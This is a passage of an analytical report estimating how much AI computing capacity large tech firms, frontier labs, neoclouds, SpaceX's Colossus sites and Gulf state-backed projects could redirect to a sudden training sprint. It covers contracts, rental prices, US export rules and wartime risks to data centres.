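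The biggest gap in the evidence is how much computing capacity Microsoft's own AI lab uses. The company said it used about 15,000 H100s to train MAI-1-preview, a large in-house model released in 2025, and Epoch AI considers its efforts less mature than Google's or Meta's. If research took 5 to 10 per cent of Microsoft's running fleet, it used 120,000 to 240,000 H100e. Including half of the machines that run OpenAI's models raises the high estimate to about 450,000. Microsoft also rents capacity from other companies. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 45 per cent of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, enough to rent 205,000 to 275,000 H100e at $1.50 to $2 an hour. The estimates exclude this rented capacity because Microsoft may have passed it on to its own customers.

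### Amazon

Amazon has been the most explicit about its shortage of capacity. In July 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon wouldn't meet demand in 2026 even after spending $220 billion that year, and that he expected the same in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026). *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that by October, customers had booked the capacity of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, for the rest of the year and most of the next. AWS's backlog of signed but undelivered business rose from $496 billion at the end of June to $578 billion three months later, a figure from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call. AWS sales were running at $184 billion a year, so the backlog equals about three years of revenue.

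Contracts cover much of Amazon's own hardware too. According to Amazon's summary of Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders, its Trainium2 chips had largely sold out and customers had reserved nearly all of the next generation. Anthropic alone was probably using 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium at the end of 2025. If Amazon's ratio of running to purchased chips matched Google's, it had roughly 1.75 million H100e running, and Anthropic was using roughly 30% to 40% of that.

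Two customers asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, its general-purpose processor, but Amazon refused because other customers needed it. Graviton isn't an AI chip, but the refusal suggests that Amazon would probably also turn down a company that tried to expand its computing quickly by buying all the AWS capacity other customers use.

Amazon is still developing its own frontier model, and it uses AI in its shops, warehouses and voice assistant. There is no good public estimate of how much compute these uses take. If research takes 5 per cent of the running fleet, a low estimate is that Amazon could redirect about 90,000 H100e. If research and products each take 10 per cent, and Amazon could redirect all of the research compute and half of the product compute, the total would be about 260,000. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of two.

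Amazon might find it easier to redirect new chips than those already in service. Jassy said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking capacity almost as fast as it arrived (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That rate is about 560,000 chips in three months. If Amazon held back a tenth of them and made some customers wait, it would have about 56,000 more chips for a sprint without switching off anything already running. It would still have to deal with customers whose contracts promised a delivery date.

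### Oracle

Oracle mostly rents its AI chips to other companies. It trains no frontier models, and its business software needs few AI chips compared with the hundreds of thousands of H100e it installs for customers such as OpenAI. In 2024 xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. Oracle had perhaps 700,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. If a tenth were between contracts or serving its own products, it might have had 70,000 to redirect, but the low estimate is close to zero.

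Oracle itself would have little use for even the 70,000, because it has no team with experience of frontier training and so fails the third test. Oracle has more influence over other companies' sprints, because it can choose which tenant gets its next building.

### The estimates together

Figures in the table are in millions of H100e at the end of 2025. "Customers" includes the chips Google uses to run Gemini for businesses. For Meta, "Products" includes the half of its lab's chips assumed to be serving users. For Microsoft, it includes all the machines the company uses to run OpenAI's models.

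| Company | Running | Customers | Products | Research | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Meta | 1.8 | almost none | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.15 |
| Microsoft | 2.4 | about 1.8 | up to 0.4 | 0.1–0.25 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | 1.75 | about 1.4 | perhaps 0.2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Oracle | 0.7 | 0.6 or more | very little | none | about 0 | 0.07 |

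If the world's stock of chips doubled between then and September 2026, as sales trends suggest, and each company's split stayed the same, all these figures would have roughly doubled. They are totals across many sites, so a frontier-scale run could use only part of this capacity.

### What redirecting would cost

Google's deal with SpaceX suggests what compute is worth during a shortage. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for compute that Epoch AI estimates at about 280,000 H100e, or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. That is at least three times the rate Epoch assumes for Meta's 2025 contracts. At that price, three months' use of 500,000 H100e, the low estimate for Google, would be worth about $5 billion, and the same period with 1.25 million, the high estimate, would be worth about $12 billion. Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The true cost would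 probably be higher, because Google couldn't find a million replacement H100e at any price, but a company that thought it had found a decisive method could afford it.

The effect on products is harder to predict. Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If slower or worse results reduced that by 5 per cent, Google would lose about $3.2 billion a quarter. Meta sells over $200 billion of advertising a year, and has credited AI recommendations with much of a 30 per cent one-year rise in the time people spent on Instagram videos. Some of this work can wait. If Meta stopped training new recommenders for a month, the existing ones would still choose videos, though a little less well each week, whereas turning off the chips that run them would make the feed worse the same day.

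Breaking customers' contracts would be far more expensive. Jassy told investors in July that customers usually commit to AI capacity for at least five years, so taking a customer's chips for a three-month sprint could cost Amazon years of revenue as well as damages. Google has little slack either. Its Cloud backlog was $462 billion in April 2026, and it expected to turn just over half of that into revenue within two years, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That averages about $29 billion a quarter, close to Cloud's entire third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion, which includes services unrelated to AI.

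Investors might also object, because companies that are borrowing to build need their revenue to arrive on time. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* that Alphabet spent $9.07 billion more cash than it brought in during the third quarter, and that its long-term debt reached $125.1 billion, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier. Its shares fell by more than 9 per cent in after-hours trading when it announced its results. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion. But shareholders can't easily block a decision about which programs run on a company's chips, and they might not learn of it until the next earnings report.

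### Whether the five have a surplus

Jassy and Pichai both describe companies with no spare computing capacity. Their account is credible as far as idle chips are concerned, because a firm with an unused stockpile would not pay a rival $920 million a month for GPUs. Because of the shortage, internal teams have probably made the easiest savings already. Alphabet cut the cost of serving each unit of Gemini output by 78 per cent during 2025, partly by using its chips more fully. Halving the hardware behind Gemini after that would be harder than it would have been a year earlier.

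Google, Meta and Microsoft have computing capacity they could redirect. Roughly half of Google's compute and nearly all of Meta's is used for the company's own work, and according to Hood's account of Microsoft's priorities, its managers put their own products and research ahead of paying cloud customers. The low estimates require only that research managers drop some projects for a better one, which labs do routinely. The high estimates are much more speculative, because none of the five companies is publicly known to have taken half the hardware away from a major product, and a chief executive would need strong early evidence that the new method worked before doing so.

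The claim that there is no surplus is close to right for Amazon and Oracle, because outside customers have booked most of their capacity. Amazon may become even more of a supplier, since it plans to offer Trainium chips outside its own cloud from late 2027. Google could also become more of a supplier. Its cloud revenue grew by 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from search, YouTube and its other consumer services grew by 11 per cent, so Google now loses more sales for each chip it keeps for itself.

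## What frontier labs and rental clouds control

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using nearly 3 million H100e of computing capacity, most of it rented from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If researchers at either lab found a better training method, they could stop their experiments and start a new run within hours, on hardware they already know how to program.

A company that rents out its chips would have to get them back before it could redirect them. Even a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice gives the customer time for a three-month sprint before it loses the chips. Suppliers still have some leverage over customers that depend on them for new chips. Anthropic's main suppliers also compete with it, and it has warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion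 on compute*). They could do that most easily by delaying new chips.

### How much compute each lab uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five American labs with the most compute. The estimates cover all the compute each lab used for research, training and serving its models in December 2025, whoever owns the chips. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.

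| Lab | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Electric power disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Rough share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Rough share of Meta's fleet |
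| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at two sites |

OpenAI told investors and the public that its compute drew 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely cover only the computing equipment, without cooling, but allows a 10 per cent chance that they cover whole buildings. It assumes that OpenAI's cloud providers bought the same mix of Nvidia chips as other buyers, which gives about 890 H100e per megawatt. As a check, Epoch also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by likely rental prices. The result was 1.64 million H100e, within 6 per cent of the main estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when they give 384,000 and 506,000.

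The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it depends on an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a rival with a reason to make Anthropic look small. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower estimate. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, about 42 per cent of what OpenAI paid, although by the memo's figures it had nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have paid less per chip, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. Epoch's data on buildings supports the higher estimate. It estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was also renting Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

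SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e, and the first phase of neighbouring Colossus 2 had 278,000. SpaceXAI had perhaps 60,000 more in rented and smaller sites. The range for DeepMind is so wide that outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more.

### What the labs could redirect

OpenAI's researchers had about half of the company's compute in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100e. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, managers could have freed much of the research compute by stopping experiments, without losing a half-trained model.

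OpenAI could have redirected 0.6 to 1.3 million H100e, by the same rule as for Google. SpaceXAI has not published a split, but if it were even, the company could have redirected about 0.3 to 0.5 million.

The figure for Anthropic needs adjusting because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to its models from their own machines. Epoch AI estimates that serving models this way used about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for those machines but may not be free to use them for research. Most of its compute went to research and training that year. If research took 60 per cent, Anthropic could have redirected roughly 0.4 to 0.9 million H100e.

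OpenAI and Anthropic together could therefore have redirected 1 million to 2.2 million H100e, compared with 1 million to 3.2 million for the five largest data-centre companies combined.

Anthropic has four kinds of chips (Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD), and Forlini reported that the company spent years building software to move work between them and between clouds. The software helps free up capacity, though Anthropic might still have to start its sprint on only one or two kinds of chips.

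These figures are a year old, and both labs have grown a great deal since. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, to above 5 million H100e by the end of the year.

Anthropic's accounts are more recent, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The bill for the third quarter alone was $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which used a later version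 of the prospectus. About $5 billion of it bought compute on short contracts. If the short contracts cost $3.30 to $4.50 per H100e-hour (SpaceX's prices, worked out below) and the rest cost $1 to $2, Anthropic was using between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100e. The true number may be lower, because the bill includes some infrastructure besides chips.

A sprint would put different pressures on a lab than on Google. Anthropic's rent is due whatever its chips are doing, so a sprint would add little to its bill. But it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, and it has no advertising business to pay the rent if it gives customers much worse service. Stopping other research would cost it nothing immediately, and since more than half of its compute is in research, that might free enough for the sprint without taking any from customers.

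### Contracted and running capacity

The labs have contracts for far more compute than they can use today. By July 2026, Air Street Press counted 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's publicly disclosed deals, almost 14 times what OpenAI had running at the end of 2025. Nvidia systems made up 10 gigawatts and AMD chips another 6. The remaining 10 were for a custom Broadcom chip that had not yet shipped in volume. Anthropic's disclosed deals came to 6 gigawatts, but the true figure is higher because its contracts with Amazon and Google are only partly stated in gigawatts.

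Anthropic's prospectus shows how long contracted computing capacity takes to arrive. Cape Fear Advisors put the company's commitments of all kinds at about $895 billion, of which Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion, or 8 per cent, in the year after September 2026. About $214 billion is subject to termination rights, or to conditions such as the supplier finding finance or a building. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Nearly all of that future capacity would arrive too late for a sprint lasting weeks or months.

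The contracts matter more for who controls each new building as it opens. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). In return it gets first claim on chips that its competitors also want. A lab that made its discovery in 2027 would start with whatever chips had been delivered by then, and a rival couldn't easily outbid it for them.

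### Neoclouds

Neoclouds rent out chips as their business, but they have promised most of their capacity to the same few buyers, which limits how much anyone else could rent from them in a hurry.

One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. That customer's share fell to 45 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, when a second customer, almost certainly OpenAI, provided 20 per cent. Epoch AI notes that no other customer reached 10 per cent. If customers' shares of chips roughly match their shares of revenue, everyone else shared about 300,000 of CoreWeave's 850,000 H100e. Some of that capacity was also under long-term contract, and demand for it was growing. Meta has a contract worth $14.2 billion that runs to the end of 2031, and Anthropic became a customer in April 2026.

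By a rough calculation, little of CoreWeave's capacity could be available at short notice. If all its contracts lasted five years and ended at evenly spaced dates, 5 per cent of its fleet, about 43,000 H100e, would come free each quarter. The real number is probably smaller, because most AI chips are less than two years old and few five-year contracts are near their end. New chips add little available capacity, because customers such as Meta usually reserve them before they arrive.

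The others are smaller or have less capacity running. Nebius agreed to supply Meta with $3 billion of compute over five years, enough for around 50,000 H100e at the prices Epoch assumes Meta pays. Nscale has committed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Microsoft, equal to about 500,000 H100e, but in July 2026 Air Street Press still listed the project as announced or being installed.

Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* about a draft of the prospectus, reports that Nscale and Lambda have also sold Anthropic capacity worth up to $86 billion. Much of that capacity doesn't exist yet. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money, and $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract lapses if Lambda doesn't secure a building lease. Crusoe has a stake in the Abilene site but not in its computers, so it could interfere with a sprint there much more easily than run one.

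A neocloud would probably struggle to sprint by itself. CoreWeave clearly knows how to run a large cluster. In June 2026 it published training results on MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark, from a cluster of 8,192 GB300s (about 21,000 H100e). But a benchmark run uses a known model and recipe, and turning a new idea into a frontier model takes researchers whom a rental company has little reason to employ. CoreWeave would also have to take chips from Microsoft or OpenAI, which together provided almost two-thirds of its revenue, and its lenders would surely object.

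Neoclouds are more likely to enable someone else's sprint. If a breakthrough needed only a few thousand chips, a small team that understood the method could rent them from a neocloud with capacity free between contracts. A well-funded startup can get considerably more. Reflection AI, which develops its own models, agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). At the prices SpaceX charges its larger tenants, that would rent about 45,000 to 60,000 H100e.

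### How Colossus changed hands

SpaceX's contracts are the best public example of a large block of compute moving from one frontier lab to another. xAI had the first 100,000 chips of Colossus 1 running in September 2024 and roughly doubled the site by February 2025. It later added 30,000 newer Blackwell chips. By October 2025 it had opened the first phase of Colossus 2, which uses only Blackwells. Musk said that training had already moved to Colossus 2 by the time he leased out Colossus 1.

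Colossus 1 may have been a spare, but SpaceX also had trouble using it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's finding that engineers ran into delays when they tried to link the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that its ageing network and mix of chips made the delays worse. These accounts could both be true. Once SpaceX had a newer site with uniform chips, the old one was worth more to a competitor that needed machines for inference.

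The companies announced on 6 May 2026 that Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 chips. Techopedia quoted Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, as saying Claude would begin running there "in the next few days". Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits because of the deal. Around the same time, xAI gave developers less than two weeks' notice that it was withdrawing one of its cheaper models, and the software blogger Willison wondered whether that model had been running on Colossus 1.

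Later that month Anthropic added part of Colossus 2. On 20 May SpaceX, which was about to go public, disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity built up. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. But after the first three months either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "I thought we might need the compute back at some point" (quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

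By June, Anthropic's contract covered about 325,000 chips. If the added chips were Blackwells from Colossus 2, Anthropic was renting a little over 500,000 H100e at about $3.30 per H100e-hour. Google agreed to pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour and can leave its contract on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Musk says Google would like more compute.

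The terms with Anthropic changed again before October. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the monthly price had increased and would be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. The 90-day clause remains, but neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

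Anthropic gained use of at least a first batch of the chips within days, because they were already installed and powered, Anthropic already ran its models on Nvidia hardware, and inference doesn't need a fast connection across the whole site. The contract took about two months to reach its full fee. A frontier-scale training run at Colossus 1 would have taken longer than days to start, because it would have run into the same network problems that SpaceX did.

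SpaceX would need much longer to get the chips back. If its researchers had found a new method in November 2026, it could not have recovered the first part of its leased capacity before April 2027, or the rest before the end of May. Anthropic, which leases the chips, could have used them for a new method immediately. In June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers or its own models if Anthropic left. Demand from Google and Reflection AI suggests that SpaceX could find other customers. But to use the chips for its own breakthrough, it would have to wait out the notice period or persuade Anthropic to leave early.

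SpaceX has also rented out more computing capacity than it seems to have planned in May. At $3.30 to $4.50 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e. Google's 280,000 and Reflection's smaller share bring the total to between 1.3 and 1.6 million. Epoch forecasts that Colossus 2 will have about 1.8 million by early 2027, which would give the two Colossus sites about 2.1 million together. SpaceXAI would be left with 0.5 to 0.8 million, about what it had at the end of 2025, even though the sites would have nearly quadrupled in size. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic may now be paying a different price per chip, but it fits with Musk's recent decisions. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine and warned engineers that they could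 lose their jobs for wasting GPUs.

### Rental prices and idle chips

The 30 per cent rise in rental prices by May 2026 followed a long fall. A one-year contract for an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, and by August 2025 a three-year contract cost about $1.30. The rise suggests that few usable chips were idle, and Epoch AI thought its most likely cause was buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

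Buyers in a hurry pay even more. Anthropic told investors that compute on short contracts "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on its multi-year contracts. Even the $3.30 an hour that SpaceX charged Anthropic is at least twice the 2025 rate for three-year contracts, though part of that gap comes from the general rise in prices. At that rate, an owner who left one H100e idle for a year would give up about $29,000, roughly the price of buying an H100, so few companies would leave chips idle if they could plug them in.

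Even when prices are high, some chips can sit idle because nobody can rent them, such as the ones Microsoft couldn't power in late 2025. High prices are also weak evidence of how heavily tenants use the chips they have already paid for. Epoch counts all the capacity available to a lab and doesn't try to measure how much of it is in use. A lab that must pay rent whether or not it uses its chips might leave some idle, but Anthropic says its customers consistently want more compute than it has.

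Renting 300,000 H100e for three months at Google's rate would cost a newcomer about $3 billion. Several companies could afford that, but they would have more trouble finding a cloud provider with that much capacity free.

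## State-backed projects in the Gulf and elsewhere

Some governments don't want to depend on renting AI compute from American companies. Epoch AI attributes 15 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 AI sales to government-backed projects, which is roughly 1.3 million H100e at average prices. That is slightly more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but it is spread over many countries, and some of the companies that own the chips rent capacity to American companies.

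Finding out who could move these chips to a new method takes some work. Announced chips may have no export licence, licensed chips may not have arrived, and delivered chips may still lack power. Once a chip is running, the host government, the owner, the tenant and the US Commerce Department may all have some say over its use.

### How much of Stargate UAE exists

The United Arab Emirates has the largest plan, a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati and US governments announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Only the first 200 megawatts could be useful in a rapid effort to exploit a research breakthrough in the coming months.

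Those 200 megawatts are late. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) quoted a promise to have them ready by September 2026. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described them as expected during 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a database entry updated on 18 November, shows no operating capacity and projects that 253,000 H100 equivalents will start up around 1 December.

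That projection is less certain than its precise date suggests. Epoch's latest satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete. Epoch compared them with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman that is more than a year behind schedule. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch expects both sites to open in December. Until there is better evidence, a list of holders should count Stargate UAE as having no capacity today and possibly 253,000 H100e within months.

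Filling the two buildings would take about 100,000 Blackwell chips, which matches the original plan reported in The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. The US export licences of November 2025 allowed G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN to buy only up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, does not make clear whether that limit applied to each company or to both combined. Even 35,000 chips would provide only about 87,500 H100e, a third of what the buildings can hold.

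G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, nevertheless said in January that the first deliveries would bring the whole 200 megawatts into service. Part of the gap may come from how the chips are counted, since TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes the licence as covering 35,000 "systems", and one system can contain several chips. The limit stopped mattering in July 2026, when the United States let G42 import AI chips without a licence until the following April. No public count shows how many chips have arrived.

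The wider US-UAE agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. A Wall Street Journal report from July 2025, quoted in a reader's comment on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, said that G42 was due to get about a fifth of the chips and that US officials had discussed cutting off its direct access. G42's share would be about 100,000 chips a year, which matches the figure in Epoch's entry for G42, Oracle or the two together. That would fill one 200-megawatt block a year.

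When it opens, the first block will be a little smaller than Colossus 1, so it will be big enough for a frontier-scale run. It would give OpenAI the equivalent of about 5 per cent of the compute that Epoch expects the company to have by the end of 2026. Epoch projects that the complete gigawatt will provide about 2 million H100e by January 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. It would have eight times the computing power of the first block but use five times the electricity, because Epoch assumes that later buildings will get more efficient chips.

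### Who could change what the chips do

At Stargate UAE, G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch. Khazna, a G42 company, is putting up the buildings. OpenAI and Oracle are to manage the cluster, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. If OpenAI's researchers found a new method, they could start using it there without asking G42 for machines, whereas G42's researchers would first have to get the machines back from OpenAI.

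The US and UAE governments designed the campus to host American hyperscalers and large businesses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The compute is reserved for those hyperscalers and for approved cloud providers, and both governments promised stricter checks on who the customers are.

OpenAI might still face objections from its host. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. If ministries come to depend on it, OpenAI could not reassign the chips to a three-month sprint without degrading a service to the UAE government, whose national company owns the building.

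Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's other investors include the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat, after G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations.

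The United States decides who in the UAE may receive advanced chips. Its current policy is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July. An exporter still needs a licence to send AI chips to the UAE unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, with no end date. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
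- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries, also with no end date.
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, until 6 April 2027.

If the two Emirati companies haven't become US companies by that date, they must apply again. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option was to form a new company based in the United States. G42 declined to comment. A new application needn't take long, because the rule gives the Commerce Secretary 30 days to decide.

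The rule is a strong check on G42's growth but a weaker one on its existing hardware. If the approval lapsed, exporters would need a licence for each new delivery, but G42 wouldn't have to return chips it already has. A transfer inside the UAE to an unapproved user would need a licence, and general bans on certain end uses still apply. But an approved company doesn't transfer anything when it switches its own chips from serving customers to training a new model, and the rule doesn't limit the size of a training run.

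G42 may have accepted stricter limits in private. The Commerce Department made the November 2025 licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Middle East Institute urged it in a memo to publish them. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether G42 promised not to allow certain kinds of work on its chips.

The US government also wants to monitor how G42's data centres are used. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary at the State Department, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", which would let US officials confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. By April G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common picture, according to a State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*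 (2026), although G42's existing compliance system, the "Regulated Technology Environment", was already operating. By Helberg's account the common picture is meant to catch forbidden users, and starting an enormous training run would not make OpenAI or G42 one of them.

American officials have also given up some opportunities to block exports. They used to argue over individual licences for companies such as G42, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official said in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) that the new rule leaves no room for that debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the rule, citing reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. The expiry date in April gives critics another chance to object.

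### What the war changed

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. A sprint might last only three months, so a single hit could put a site out of use for its whole length.

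Stargate UAE is an obvious target for Iran. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the construction site. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. The fourth test is whether an outsider can veto the move. Iran may now have such a veto because it could stop the chips working, even though it has no legal claim on them.

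By September the UAE was redesigning the campus. Four of Reuters' sources said the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread across a network of data centres around the country instead of built on a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Three sources said the new design includes interceptors and jamming equipment. The first gigawatt seems likely to stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final design or what the changes would cost.

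Dispersal would protect the compute as a whole but make it less useful for a single very large training run. SpaceX had trouble linking campuses little more than 10 miles apart, and the Emirati mountains, in the north and north-east, are much further than that from Abu Dhabi. Scattered halls could still run many copies of a finished model. They could also give the Emirati military separate machines that no American company manages, although none of Reuters' sources described the plan that way.

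### Saudi Arabia and HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia's national AI company, HUMAIN, has a much larger gap between the number of chips it plans to buy and the number the US has licensed. In November 2025 it said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which would be about 1.5 million H100e if all of them were GB300s. The Commerce Department has licensed up to 35,000 chips, less than 6 per cent of the planned 600,000.

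HUMAIN will not have even that many running soon. In October 2026 it announced a programme with Nvidia for around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, according to Hancock (2026), *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. The first phase was to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are Blackwells, the remaining 34 megawatts would provide less than 30,000 H100e for everyone else.

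TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were already serving HUMAIN's customers, but gave no number.

American companies also have a claim on much of what HUMAIN hopes to build. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with HUMAIN for xAI. At the Middle East Institute's figure of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that site would hold about 250,000 chips. Amazon announced the same month that it would deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI chips at a HUMAIN site in Riyadh. If both projects use chips from the 600,000 HUMAIN plans, xAI and Amazon would control the use of two-thirds of them. The share may be smaller, since Amazon could install its own Trainium chips. Amazon also has a separate Saudi cloud project that was due to open in 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity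 with AMD and Cisco*).

Money is another obstacle. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported that the state oil company had bought nearly half of HUMAIN from its founder and owner, the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The price values the whole company at about $5.3 billion. At the prices Epoch uses for the slightly older GB200, 600,000 chips would cost $20 billion to $25 billion, excluding buildings and power. The Saudi state could find that sum, but it is several times HUMAIN's current value.

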